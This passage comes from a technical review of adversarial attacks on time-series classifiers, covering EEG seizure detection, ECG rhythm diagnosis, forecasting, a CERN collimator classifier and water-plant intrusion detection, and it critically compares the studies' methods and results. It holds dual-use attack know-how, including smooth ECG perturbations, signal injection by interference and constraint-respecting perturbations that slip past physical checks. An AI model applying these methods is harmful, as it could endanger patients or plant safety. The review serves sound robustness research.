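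Hossen and colleagues then scaled the recorded interference and added it in software to stored EEG from a public epilepsy dataset. Without the interference, a convolutional network labelled 99.2% of the test recordings correctly as seizure or normal. Its accuracy fell to 36.8% with the sine wave, 25.6% with a square wave and 20% with random noise between 4 and 7 Hz. The network's precision and recall with the random noise show that it labelled every recording a seizure, and seizures made up 20% of the data.

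These signals were universal in the sense that they did not depend on the EEG, but they were not computed from a gradient. They were also much stronger than the perturbations in the other studies. Hossen and colleagues scaled them to a range comparable to the EEG, whereas the speller templates were more than 20 dB below it. A weak, carefully shaped template would be harder to deliver this way, because the amplifier distorts the signal it recovers. Even the 10 Hz sine wave arrived with frequencies that the antenna had not sent.

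## Electrocardiograms: perturbations that must look like a heartbeat

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin. Doctors learn to read the curve by eye, so an attacker who wants a false diagnosis may have to fool a classifier without a cardiologist noticing the tampering.

A norm limit does not ensure that a perturbed ECG still looks like a heartbeat. A perturbation that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 at every measurement has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms as one that stays at +0.1 for the first half of the recording and at −0.1 for the second. The first makes the whole trace jagged, while the second adds a single jump and otherwise leaves the shape of each heartbeat unchanged. A slow wave with three times the amplitude might pass for the drift that breathing causes in real ECGs.

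### Smoothing the perturbation during the search

PGD tends to produce conspicuous perturbations. It pushes many values to +ε or −ε and switches abruptly between them, which leaves square steps in the trace that no heart would produce. *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2020) presents a version that avoids these steps, and their 2019 preprint, *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, describes the method in detail.

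The data came from a 2017 competition run by PhysioNet, a public archive of medical signals. They consist of 8,528 single-channel ECGs, each 9 to about 60 seconds long and sampled 300 times per second. A 13-layer convolutional network classified them as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm linked to strokes), other rhythms or noise, with about 88% accuracy.

Instead of changing the ECG x directly, the attack searches for a raw perturbation θ and adds a smoothed version of it:

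x′ = x + (1/5) · Σᵢ θ ⊛ K(sᵢ, σᵢ)

Each K is a Gaussian kernel, a list of s weights that add up to 1 and are largest in the middle. The convolution ⊛ replaces every value of θ with a weighted average of its neighbours. Han and colleagues average the results of five kernels, with widths from 5 to 19 measurements. The widest covers 63 milliseconds.

With these kernels, a single spike of height 10 in θ shrinks to about 1.7 and a zigzag between +10 and −10 to about 0.4, while a long plateau keeps its full height. Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation could therefore remove the parts that caused the misclassification, so Han and colleagues run 20 steps of ordinary PGD to get a starting θ, then 40 more in which the gradient passes through the smoothing. They clip θ to ±10 after every step.

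Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, the smoothed perturbation also stays within ±10. PGD's search space therefore already includes every smoothed perturbation, so requiring smoothness, like requiring universality, cannot strengthen an ideal attack at the same ε.

The smooth attack changed the label of 74% of the test ECGs that the network had classified correctly. For atrial fibrillation, Han and colleagues counted only a change to "normal", the most dangerous mistake. The preprint gives ε = 10 without a unit and omits the power of the recordings, so the perturbation's size cannot be converted to decibels.

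Two clinicians, one a heart-rhythm specialist, then compared 250 pairs of original and altered ECGs. On average, they judged that both ECGs belonged to the same class in 246.5 of the pairs.

A second test was harder for the attack because the clinicians had to pick the altered trace in each pair. They were right for 95% of 100 pairs made with ordinary PGD and 62% of 100 pairs made with the smooth attack, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they saw nothing odd, they recognised the alteration in about 90% of the PGD pairs and 24% of the smooth ones. Han and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call the smooth examples indistinguishable from the originals.

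They also tested how exact the perturbation has to be. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to a successful example, smoothed the perturbation again and repeated this 1,000 times. The network misclassified all 1,000 results. But smoothing reduces such noise to a standard deviation of about 1.5, so the test shows only that the attack tolerates small errors in shape, and it does not cover errors in timing.

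### Editing a stored recording

*ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two attackers. The first can edit a stored recording, such as a doctor who wants to deceive an insurer's checking software or a hacker who intercepts the upload from a home monitor. This attacker has the complete recording and can compute a perturbation specific to it. The second has to inject a signal while the device is measuring. As with live brain recordings, the complete recording does not exist yet, so this attacker needs a signal prepared in advance.

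A small perturbation preserves the features that distinguish a patient's ECG from other people's. An attacker with access to stored data could instead swap in another person's ECG, but heartbeats differ between people almost as fingerprints do, so a comparison with the patient's earlier recordings would expose the swap.

Chen and colleagues measure a perturbation δ by the variance of its steps:

smoothness score = var(δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁)

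A lower score means a smoother perturbation. Their attack minimises this score plus a penalty that stays positive until the network returns the attacker's chosen label. For comparison, they also ran the attack with the squared ℓ2 norm instead of the score.

Chen and colleagues attacked a 34-layer residual network trained on the PhysioNet data. They took 1,300 ECGs that the network classified correctly and tried to make it misclassify each one as each of the three wrong classes. The smoothness version of the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time for every pair of true and target class, and the ℓ2 version at least 95%. The search has no fixed amplitude budget and can keep enlarging the perturbation until it works, so these rates are less impressive than they look. The sizes of the successful perturbations would be more informative, but Chen and colleagues do not report them.

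Chen and colleagues asked online participants to compare the smooth and ℓ2 versions of 600 ECGs with the originals. For 81% of the ECGs, most of the five participants who compared them thought the smooth version was closer to the original. Three cardiologists also diagnosed 12 originals and 36 altered traces, and gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. They seem to have noticed some of the perturbations but attributed them to instrument noise. Their diagnoses are little evidence for the benefit of smoothness, since the ℓ2 perturbations didn't change them either. The researchers suggest that cardiologists rely on the intervals between peaks, which the perturbations mostly left unchanged.

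### Wasserstein distance as a measure of size

A doctor would hardly notice a heartbeat that arrives slightly late, but the shift can be large in any norm, because a steep peak now lies where the trace used to be flat. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, therefore limit the Wasserstein distance. It treats a series as a row of piles of earth and measures how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn one series into the other. For two series u and v, it is

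Σᵢ | Σⱼ≤ᵢ (uⱼ − vⱼ) |

Moving a peak by ten measurements produces ten times the Wasserstein distance of moving it by one, while the ℓ∞ distance may be the same for both.

This measure has a weakness of its own, which appears if one applies the formulas to three simple perturbations of a series with 96 measurements:

| Perturbation | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Smoothness score | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
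| Alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 4.8 |
| +0.1 in the first half, −0.1 in the second | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 230 |
| +0.1 throughout | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0 | 466 |

The norms do not distinguish the three perturbations, and the other two measures rank them in opposite orders. The jagged perturbation has the smallest Wasserstein distance because each rise cancels the fall next to it. A constant shift has the largest, even though it leaves the shape of the heartbeat unchanged. A Wasserstein limit therefore suits small shifts in time but does not exclude jagged perturbations.

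Wang and colleagues' attack takes a PGD step, clips the result to an ℓ∞ limit and then moves it by gradient descent until it is within the Wasserstein limit. On three ECG datasets from the UCR archive, it changed up to 100% of labels on ECG5000, 62% on ECG200 and 74% on ECGFiveDays. On the last two, which have only two classes, success eventually fell as the limits grew. As in Rathore and colleagues' tests, this decline is a sign that the search was incomplete.

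Wang and colleagues also report that their attack usually beat ordinary PGD at the same scale. They set PGD's ε to the largest change at any measurement in the Wasserstein examples. All of those examples were therefore within PGD's limit, so its lower success again reflects a weak search. They support their claim that Wasserstein examples look more natural with a few plotted curves, but did not test it on clinicians.

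### Injecting a signal during the measurement

*Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reported that Han and colleagues thought their attack would be difficult to reproduce on data from a real device such as a smartphone. Chen and colleagues designed their second attack for an attacker near the patient who uses electromagnetic interference to add a signal to the sensor's readings. This attacker does not know when the recording starts, and the ECG device filters the signal it picks up.

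The search averages over random shifts, as the radar and speech attacks do. It also removes the perturbation's components below 0.05 Hz and at the mains frequency (50 or 60 Hz), because ECG devices usually filter them out. Each perturbation is a class-specific universal perturbation that aims to change one class to a chosen label, such as normal rhythm to atrial fibrillation. The attacker has to guess the patient's rhythm beforehand, which is easiest when the patient is healthy.

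For each of the 12 pairs, Chen and colleagues computed ten perturbations, each from a single ECG. They added every perturbation to 100 other ECGs at 200 random shifts.

| | Stored recording | Injection (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | One per ECG and target | One per pair of classes |
| Timing | Exact | Random |
| Lowest success for any pair | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| Size of perturbation | Not reported | Not reported |
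| Judged by people | Yes | No |

The injected perturbations had an average success rate of 99.64%. Surprisingly, a signal computed from one ECG works on almost all others of its class. This may be partly because a 30-second ECG contains dozens of heartbeats, and random shifts line each of them up with many different parts of the perturbation, so the search covers much more variety than one example suggests.

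The perturbations may also have been large. Chen and colleagues set a maximum size and also a minimum, because larger perturbations are more likely to work on other ECGs, but they publish neither value. They also did not test random noise of equal strength. Any strong enough disturbance might make the classifier label an ECG as "noise", but it is harder to explain in this way why 99.97% of attempts to have atrial fibrillation classified as a normal rhythm succeeded.

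When Chen and colleagues shortened the perturbations from 30 seconds to as little as 5, the success rate fell considerably for most pairs, but more slowly when the target was atrial fibrillation. They suggest that the network labels a whole recording as fibrillation if any part of it looks like fibrillation.

They had no patient simulator, a device that feeds artificial heartbeats into ECG equipment, and ran no physical experiment. Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) ran one in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, against a classifier that labels each heartbeat separately. They built a signal generator that injects perturbations into the readings of an ECG sensor. Over two minutes, it changed the diagnosis in 3 to 5 of 40 attempts, or about 10%. The classifiers and attacks differ too much to compare this rate directly with the simulated 99.64%, but the result suggests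 that simulated shifts and filters may not cover everything that happens to an injected signal.

### The cost of smoothness and the cost of universality

Two defence studies ran PGD and the smooth attack of Han and colleagues at the same ε, which shows how much smoothing weakens the attack. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, attacked groups of three networks that average their outputs, using the PhysioNet data and 12-channel ECGs from a 2018 competition in China. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, attacked a single defended network on individual heartbeats from MIT-BIH, an older collection. The table gives accuracy in per cent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

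| Data and network | No attack | ε | PGD | Smooth attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet, undefended | 83.8 | 10 | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| PhysioNet, undefended | 83.8 | 50 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 12-channel, undefended | 80.3 | 0.025 | 33.0 | 29.1 |
| 12-channel, undefended | 80.3 | 0.05 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| PhysioNet, adversarially trained | 83.4 | 50 | 53.3 | 59.2 |
| PhysioNet, adversarially trained | 83.4 | 75 | 25.8 | 36.0 |
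| MIT-BIH, defended | 92.4 | 0.1 | 85.3 | 89.6 |
| MIT-BIH, defended | 92.4 | 0.3 | 23.2 | 78.2 |

Requiring the perturbations to be smooth barely weakened the attack against the undefended networks. On the 12-channel data, the smooth attack even did better than PGD, which would not have happened if PGD's search had been perfect. Smoothing the gradient may have helped the search by averaging out abrupt changes of sign.

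Smoothing reduced the attack's success more against the defended networks, and in the last row it removed most of that success. The defences may not be the only reason. Chen, Si and colleagues used the same kernels as Han and colleagues, but the MIT-BIH heartbeats have 125 measurements per second, so the widest kernel covered 152 milliseconds instead of 63. That is longer than the main spike of a normal heartbeat, and smoothing over that span removes much more of the perturbation's detail.

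The disadvantage of using a universal perturbation is harder to establish for ECGs. The two success rates from *ECGadv* differ by less than a percentage point, but without the perturbation sizes we cannot tell how much extra amplitude the injected signal needed. In the closest comparison at equal amplitude, Rathore and colleagues found that a universal signal lowered accuracy on ECG5000 only about a tenth as much as BIM did, though the universal signal came from a limited search.

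These figures suggest only tentatively that universality hinders an attacker far more than smoothness does, because they come from different recordings, networks and searches. A proper comparison would run PGD, smooth PGD, a universal attack and a smooth universal attack on one network at one ε.

### Defences

The defended network of Chen, Si and colleagues combines adversarial training with two changes to the architecture. It learns to suppress internal channels that matter little for the predicted class, because attacked inputs often activate channels that clean ones rarely use. Its final layers consist of units that compute

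‖z − w‖∞ + b

where z is the list of features they receive. If no feature changes by more than some amount, the output cannot change by more than that amount either. This guarantee starts only at the features, and the convolutional layers before them can still amplify a small change in the ECG.

The network was trained on MIT-BIH against perturbations of up to 0.1 and held up well within that limit. At 0.2, PGD reduced its accuracy to 53.3%. This drop matters for universal attacks because they often need larger perturbations, but neither defence study tested one.

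Chen, Si and colleagues report a robustness score of 91.03% under PGD, which they define as accuracy on clean data multiplied by average accuracy under attack. The score cannot be right under that definition, because clean accuracy was 92.44% and the product would be only 85.5% (0.9244 × 0.9244) even if no attack had succeeded. The accuracies at each ε are a better guide to robustness.

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on clean ECGs. In Wiedeman and Wang's experiments, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the PhysioNet data, but from 80.3% to 58.4% on the 12-channel data. Their method avoids most of this loss by making its three networks differ from each other. One receives the full signal and the others receive different frequency bands, and a penalty discourages them from learning correlated features. When the networks disagree, the system can pass the ECG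 to a doctor.

This did little for accuracy under attack. PGD at ε = 50 still left only 5.6% of labels correct on the PhysioNet data. But averaged over all possible thresholds for calling a prediction uncertain, the system flagged 68% of its mistakes, compared with 16% for three ordinary networks. This helps only if a doctor has time to read the flagged ECGs.

*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction in Pediatric Congenital Heart Disease* (2025) tries to use more realistic attacks in the adversarial training of a network that detects weak pumping of the heart in children. The method uses the Gaussian smoothing of Han and colleagues and also perturbs a compressed representation of the ECG, from which a decoder rebuilds a plausible trace.

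Han and colleagues propose a defence outside the classifier, which is to certify that nobody has altered the data between the device and the analysis. This would stop an attacker who edits stored recordings but not one who injects a signal at the electrodes, because the device would certify the altered measurements as genuine.

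## Industrial sensors: overlapping windows and physical laws

Monitoring software in a factory or water plant usually classifies a continuous stream of measurements one window at a time, moving forward by one or a few measurements between windows. The windows overlap, so each measurement appears in several inputs. The sensors also measure parts of the same physical system, so their readings have to agree with each other. An attack constrained only by a norm limit on each input may need one measurement to have different values in different windows, which nobody could send, or need sensor readings that contradict each other, which a simple check would expose.

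### Four windows, four values for one measurement

Suppose each window has four measurements and starts one measurement after the previous window. Measurement 4 is then the fourth value in window 1, the third in window 2, the second in window 3 and the first in window 4.

The linear classifier from the first section has weights (1, −1, 1, −1). A reading that falls by 0.4 at every step scores +0.8 in every window. With ε = 0.25, a PGD attack that treats each window separately adds (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) to every one. Each score drops to −0.2 and every label flips. But the attack has given measurement 4 two contradictory values:

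| Window | Position of measurement 4 | Change to measurement 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fourth | +0.25 |
| 2 | Third | −0.25 |
| 3 | Second | +0.25 |
| 4 | First | −0.25 |

The sensor sends measurement 4 only once, so only one of these values can exist. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* that the attacker also cannot revise data that has already reached the monitor.

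Let pₜ be the single change that the attacker makes to measurement t. The score of window 1 changes by p₁ − p₂ + p₃ − p₄ and the score of window 2 by p₂ − p₃ + p₄ − p₅. These changes add up to p₁ − p₅, which cannot be lower than −0.5. To flip both labels, the two scores would have to fall by more than 1.6 in total, so no two neighbouring windows can both flip. The attacker's best option is to alternate pₜ between −0.25 and +0.25, which flips every second window and reduces the success rate from 100% to 50%.

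If the weights were (1, 1, 1, 1), keeping the perturbation consistent across overlapping windows would not weaken the attack, because subtracting 0.25 from every measurement lowers every score by 1.0. The average change in a linear classifier's score over a long stream is limited by the sum of its weights, as it is over random delays in the radar example. Overlap therefore hinders an attack most when the classifier responds to rapid fluctuations and least when it responds to the general level of the signal.

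### What consistency costs an attack on forecasts

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, turn this requirement into a formal constraint. Their task is forecasting, not classification: the networks they attack predict the next 96 values from the last 96. If window n starts at measurement n, and δₙ,ₗ is the change to its l-th value, the constraint is

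δₙ,ₗ₊₁ = δₙ₊₁,ₗ = pₙ₊ₗ  and  |pₜ| ≤ ε · |vₜ|

The first part requires neighbouring windows to contain the same change to any measurement they share. The second limits each change to a fraction ε of the reading vₜ. With the paper's ε of 0.1, a reading of 50 can change by up to 5, and a reading of zero cannot change.

Their attack searches for one p for the whole stream. In each of ten iterations, it

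1. computes the gradient of the forecast error for every window,
2. adds up all the gradients that belong to the same measurement,
3. combines this sum with the sums from earlier iterations, and
4. moves the measurement by a tenth of its budget in the direction of the sign, then clips it to the limit.

The table shows the percentage increase in mean squared error caused by white-box attacks on TimesNet, a convolutional network, with road traffic data. The older attacks gave the same measurement different values in different windows, so Su and colleagues made them consistent by picking one of those values at random.

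| Attack | Separate perturbation for each window | One value for each measurement |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 59.6 | 2.8 |
| FGSM | 85.9 | 3.8 |
| ADJM (designed for forecasting) | 105.3 | 1.2 |
| Su and colleagues | – | 15.5 |

Picking values at random removes nearly all of the older attacks' effect. Searching for one shared perturbation works much better, but it causes only about a quarter as much damage as unconstrained PGD and a seventh as much as unconstrained ADJM.

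FGSM is the better baseline here because PGD took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, which was too few to reach the budget's limit from an unfavourable random start. Enforcing consistency reduced the damage by about four-fifths relative to FGSM.

This comparison covers one network and one dataset. Averaged over four networks, the consistent attack raised the error by 9.5% on road traffic, 10.9% on electricity transformers and 25.7% on electricity consumption. The unconstrained attacks also lost their advantage against networks whose weights the attacker did not know. When Su and colleagues applied perturbations computed on TimesNet to the three other networks, no attack raised the average error by as much as 1%, and their own did slightly better than the rest.

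Their attack also needs up to 191 measurements that come after the one it changes. It chooses each change using windows ending as many as 95 measurements later, and it compares each window's forecast with the 96 true values that follow. A stored log contains these later measurements, but an attacker altering a live sensor would have to predict them.

These constraints could affect attacks on classifiers quite differently, but Su and colleagues leave classifiers to future work. A forecast's error grows with any additional perturbation in the right direction, whereas a label changes only when the score crosses the decision boundary.

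### Between the instance-specific and the universal attack

A stream of 1,000 measurements contains 905 overlapping windows of length 96. An instance-specific attacker who treats each window separately chooses 96 values per window, or 86,880 in total. If overlapping windows must agree on the measurements they share, the attacker chooses 1,000 values, one per measurement. A universal perturbation has 96 values in total.

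By the argument from the first section, the consistent attack cannot do better than the instance-specific one at the same amplitude limit. The comparison with a universal perturbation needs more care. Adding the same signal v to every overlapping window would itself break the rule, since a measurement that is fourth in one window is third in the next. Only a constant v avoids this. But the attacker can repeat v in a loop, as in the radar and speech attacks, which gives each measurement a single value. The loop is then one of the perturbations available to an attacker who knows the whole stream, so

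damage of best loop ≤ damage of best stream perturbation ≤ damage of best separate perturbations

A stream perturbation resembles a universal one because many inputs share it, but it also resembles an instance-specific one because the attacker computes it for a particular recording. A class-specific universal perturbation also falls between the two, but it depends only on the input's class, so the attacker can prepare it before the recording exists.

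If the monitor cuts the stream into non-overlapping windows, each measurement belongs to only one window, so the consistent attack is the same as an instance-specific attack.

### Aligning a crystal at the Large Hadron Collider

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) also uses the consistency rule, in a study of a classifier at CERN. The Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. This effect, called channeling, occurs only within a narrow range of angles, so operators rotate the crystal while watching two beam-loss monitors. At the right angle, losses near the crystal usually fall and losses at the absorber rise sharply.

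A convolutional network helps the operators find this angle. It reads windows of up to 630 measurements from both monitors and labels each window "channeling", "no channeling" or "partial well". A partial well is a weaker trapping effect that the operators want to avoid. The network labelled 93.9% of 296 test windows correctly.

No intruder is involved here. Fink and colleagues use attack algorithms to find the worst noise that the monitors could plausibly produce. They limit the change at each time step t, on monitor c, to

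δₜ,c = σ_c · (0.10 · uₜ + 0.02 · wₜ,c)

where σ_c is the standard deviation of that monitor's signal, and u and w lie between −1 and 1. The term u is the same for both monitors because fluctuations in the beam affect both. The term w stands for each monitor's own electronic noise.

Each reading can therefore move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the changes to the two monitors can differ by at most 0.04. An ordinary ℓ∞ limit of 0.12 would let them differ by 0.24. This matters because channeling makes the two signals move in opposite directions. PGD changed the label of 20.6% of the test windows under the noise-based limit and 33.1% under the ordinary one. With the noise limits doubled, it changed 60.8%.

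The software also rescales every window to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and adds zeros in front of short windows. When Fink and colleagues ignored these steps and attacked the rescaled numbers directly, PGD appeared to succeed on 90.5% of the windows. After going through the real software, only 23.3% were still misclassified and within the limits. Overlapping windows can also be rescaled by different amounts. A change of 0.2 in the raw signal becomes 0.1 in a window with a standard deviation of 2 and 0.05 in one with a standard deviation of 4, so an attacker has to make overlapping windows agree in the raw readings.

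All these rates are for separate windows. Fink and colleagues tested overlapping windows on one scan, which they chose because it contained all three classes. They computed a single perturbation for windows 190 to 205, and it changed the labels in that region from "channeling" to "partial well". An operator who trusted the new labels would miss the right angle and have to repeat the scan. This single qualitative example doesn't show how often such a perturbation exists.

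The 16 windows also do not count as 16 independent successes. If each is 630 measurements long, the first and last share 615. The network also averages its features over all time steps before it assigns a label, so moving the window by one measurement should barely affect the result. The same was true of the linear classifier with four equal weights, for which consistency required nothing extra.

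### Readings that have to agree with each other

Sharing noise between two monitors is a mild example of a relation between sensors. Conservation laws are stricter. Suppose a tank with a floor area of 2 m² receives 0.5 m³ of water per minute and releases 0.3 m³. Its level h has to rise by 0.1 m per minute, and a monitor can check whether

2 · Δh − inflow + outflow = 0

An attacker who hides the rise by reporting a constant level makes the left side equal −0.2 and triggers an alarm. If the attacker also reports an inflow of 0.3 m³, the equation holds again. This second perturbation is larger in any norm but harder to detect. Zizzo and colleagues describe the same problem in data from a water-treatment testbed, where a frozen level reading still raises an alarm because it is inconsistent with the rest of the plant.

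Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, build such relations into the search. A classifier f labels an input by the sign of its score, and y is +1 or −1 according to the true class. Given n sample inputs from one class, the universal version looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on all of them and keeps every relation gⱼ within its limit bⱼ:

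minimise ½‖δ‖²  subject to  gⱼ(xᵢ + δ) ≤ bⱼ  and  y · f(xᵢ + δ) < 0  for all i and j

Often no perturbation meets all these conditions at once. The method therefore turns each condition into a cost, using a standard technique called the augmented Lagrangian. If h is the amount by which δ breaks a condition, the cost is

λ · h + (ρ/2) · h²

Here λ is an adjustable price and ρ a penalty weight. The result is a min-max problem, in which the search lowers the total cost by changing δ and raises it by changing the prices. Each iteration

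1. moves δ a small step downhill on the total cost,
2. raises the price of every broken condition by ρ · h and lowers the price of conditions that δ meets with room to spare, and
3. at set intervals, increases ρ for conditions that δ still breaks, up to a maximum.

Suppose λ = 0, ρ = 1 and δ violates a condition by 0.3. The penalty is 0.045, and λ then rises to 0.3. If δ violates the condition by 0.3 again in the next iteration, the penalty is 0.135, three times as large. The algorithm finally returns the δ that worked on the most sample inputs. The individual version solves the same problem for a single input.

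### Two sensor logs and three tables

Nishad and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. Two of them, SWaT and WADI, are time series logged from a water-treatment testbed and a water-distribution testbed. However, the classifiers for these two have exactly one input per sensor or actuator (51 for SWaT and 123 for WADI), which suggests that they label each moment separately. The other three datasets are tables of loan applications (LCLD), network traffic (IDS) and traffic from medical devices (IoMT).

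If the water classifiers do label one moment at a time, their inputs do not overlap. A universal perturbation is then a constant offset on each sensor, which meets the consistency rule automatically. But a law about change over time, like the one for the tank, cannot be applied within a single input.

For the water data, Nishad and colleagues estimated one linear relation from normal readings instead of writing down physical laws. They found a vector c for which c · x is close to zero when x is a normal reading. In the SWaT test data, c · x averaged 0.0098 for normal readings and 0.1687 for anomalous ones. A perturbed reading passes if c · (x + δ) is at most one standard deviation above the normal average.

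A linear relation is easy for a universal perturbation to respect, because

c · (x + δ) = c · x + c · δ

If c · δ is zero, adding the perturbation δ to any reading preserves a linear relation with coefficients c. If the relation is nonlinear, such as one involving the ratio of two sensors' values, the same δ can preserve it in one reading and break it in another.

The learned relation is also much weaker than a physical law. It sets only an upper limit on c · x, so a reading with a strongly negative value would pass even though normal readings stay near zero. It also doesn't require the value for an on/off pump to be exactly on or off, which a plant could easily check.

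In the next table, an attack succeeds if the classifier is wrong and the perturbed input satisfies the relations. All perturbations have an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.4, about 8–9% of the average norm of a reading in the water data. CAP is the new method, ConAML is an earlier one that handles only linear relations, and "older" is the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which ignores relations. Times are for computing one universal perturbation.

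| Data | CAP, success (%) | ConAML, success (%) | Older, success (%) | CAP, time (s) | ConAML, time (s) | Older, time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 49.6 | 10.7 | 0 | 2.6 | 458 | 284 |
| WADI | 12.2 | 1.1 | 0 | 3.3 | 415 | 395 |
| LCLD | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 18.5 | 843 | 883 |
| IDS | 58.3 | 10.3 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 415 | 388 |
| IoMT | 75.4 | 35.1 | 0 | 3.6 | 416 | 337 |

CAP is faster largely because it handles all the sample inputs in parallel, while the other two methods go through them one by one.

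For individual perturbations, Nishad and colleagues compared CAP with PGD and MoEvA2, an evolutionary search that also respects relations. They ran each method for 300 steps, and the times are per step.

| Data | CAP, success (%) | MoEvA2, success (%) | PGD, success (%) | CAP, time (ms) | MoEvA2, time (ms) | PGD, time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 91.2 | 89.0 | 32.8 | 6.1 | 118 | 2.7 |
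| WADI | 25.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 118 | 2.4 |
| LCLD | 45.2 | 19.4 | 0 | 323 | 368 | 178 |
| IDS | 83.8 | 63.4 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 120 | 2.7 |
| IoMT | 97.8 | 95.2 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 125 | 2.8 |

On the water data, the universal version of CAP succeeded about half as often as the individual one. Preparing the universal version for SWaT took 2.6 seconds, and it needs no computation after that. The individual version took about 1.8 seconds per reading (300 steps of 6.1 ms), which would be too slow for a log that records every second. That test ran on CPUs, and a GPU might be faster.

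MoEvA2 improved with 625 steps and a larger population of candidates. It then nearly matched CAP on SWaT (90.0% against 90.4%) and beat it on loan applications (69.4% against 56.6%). Each MoEvA2 step on SWaT took 572 ms, compared with 5.3 ms for CAP.

PGD's low success rate does not show how much the relations hinder an attack, because the published rates combine two possible kinds of failure. Some perturbations may have failed to fool the classifier, while others may have fooled it but broken a relation. Running CAP with and without the relations would measure their effect directly.

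The universal tests used only normal inputs, so the perturbations are class-specific. On the water data, an attack succeeds when the classifier reports an anomaly although nothing is wrong. Frequent false alarms could lead operators to ignore the monitor, but an intruder who has opened a valve needs the classifier to label anomalous readings normal. This is probably harder under a realistic physical check, because the readings already break the plant's normal relations, and the perturbation has to restore those relations as well as fool the classifier.
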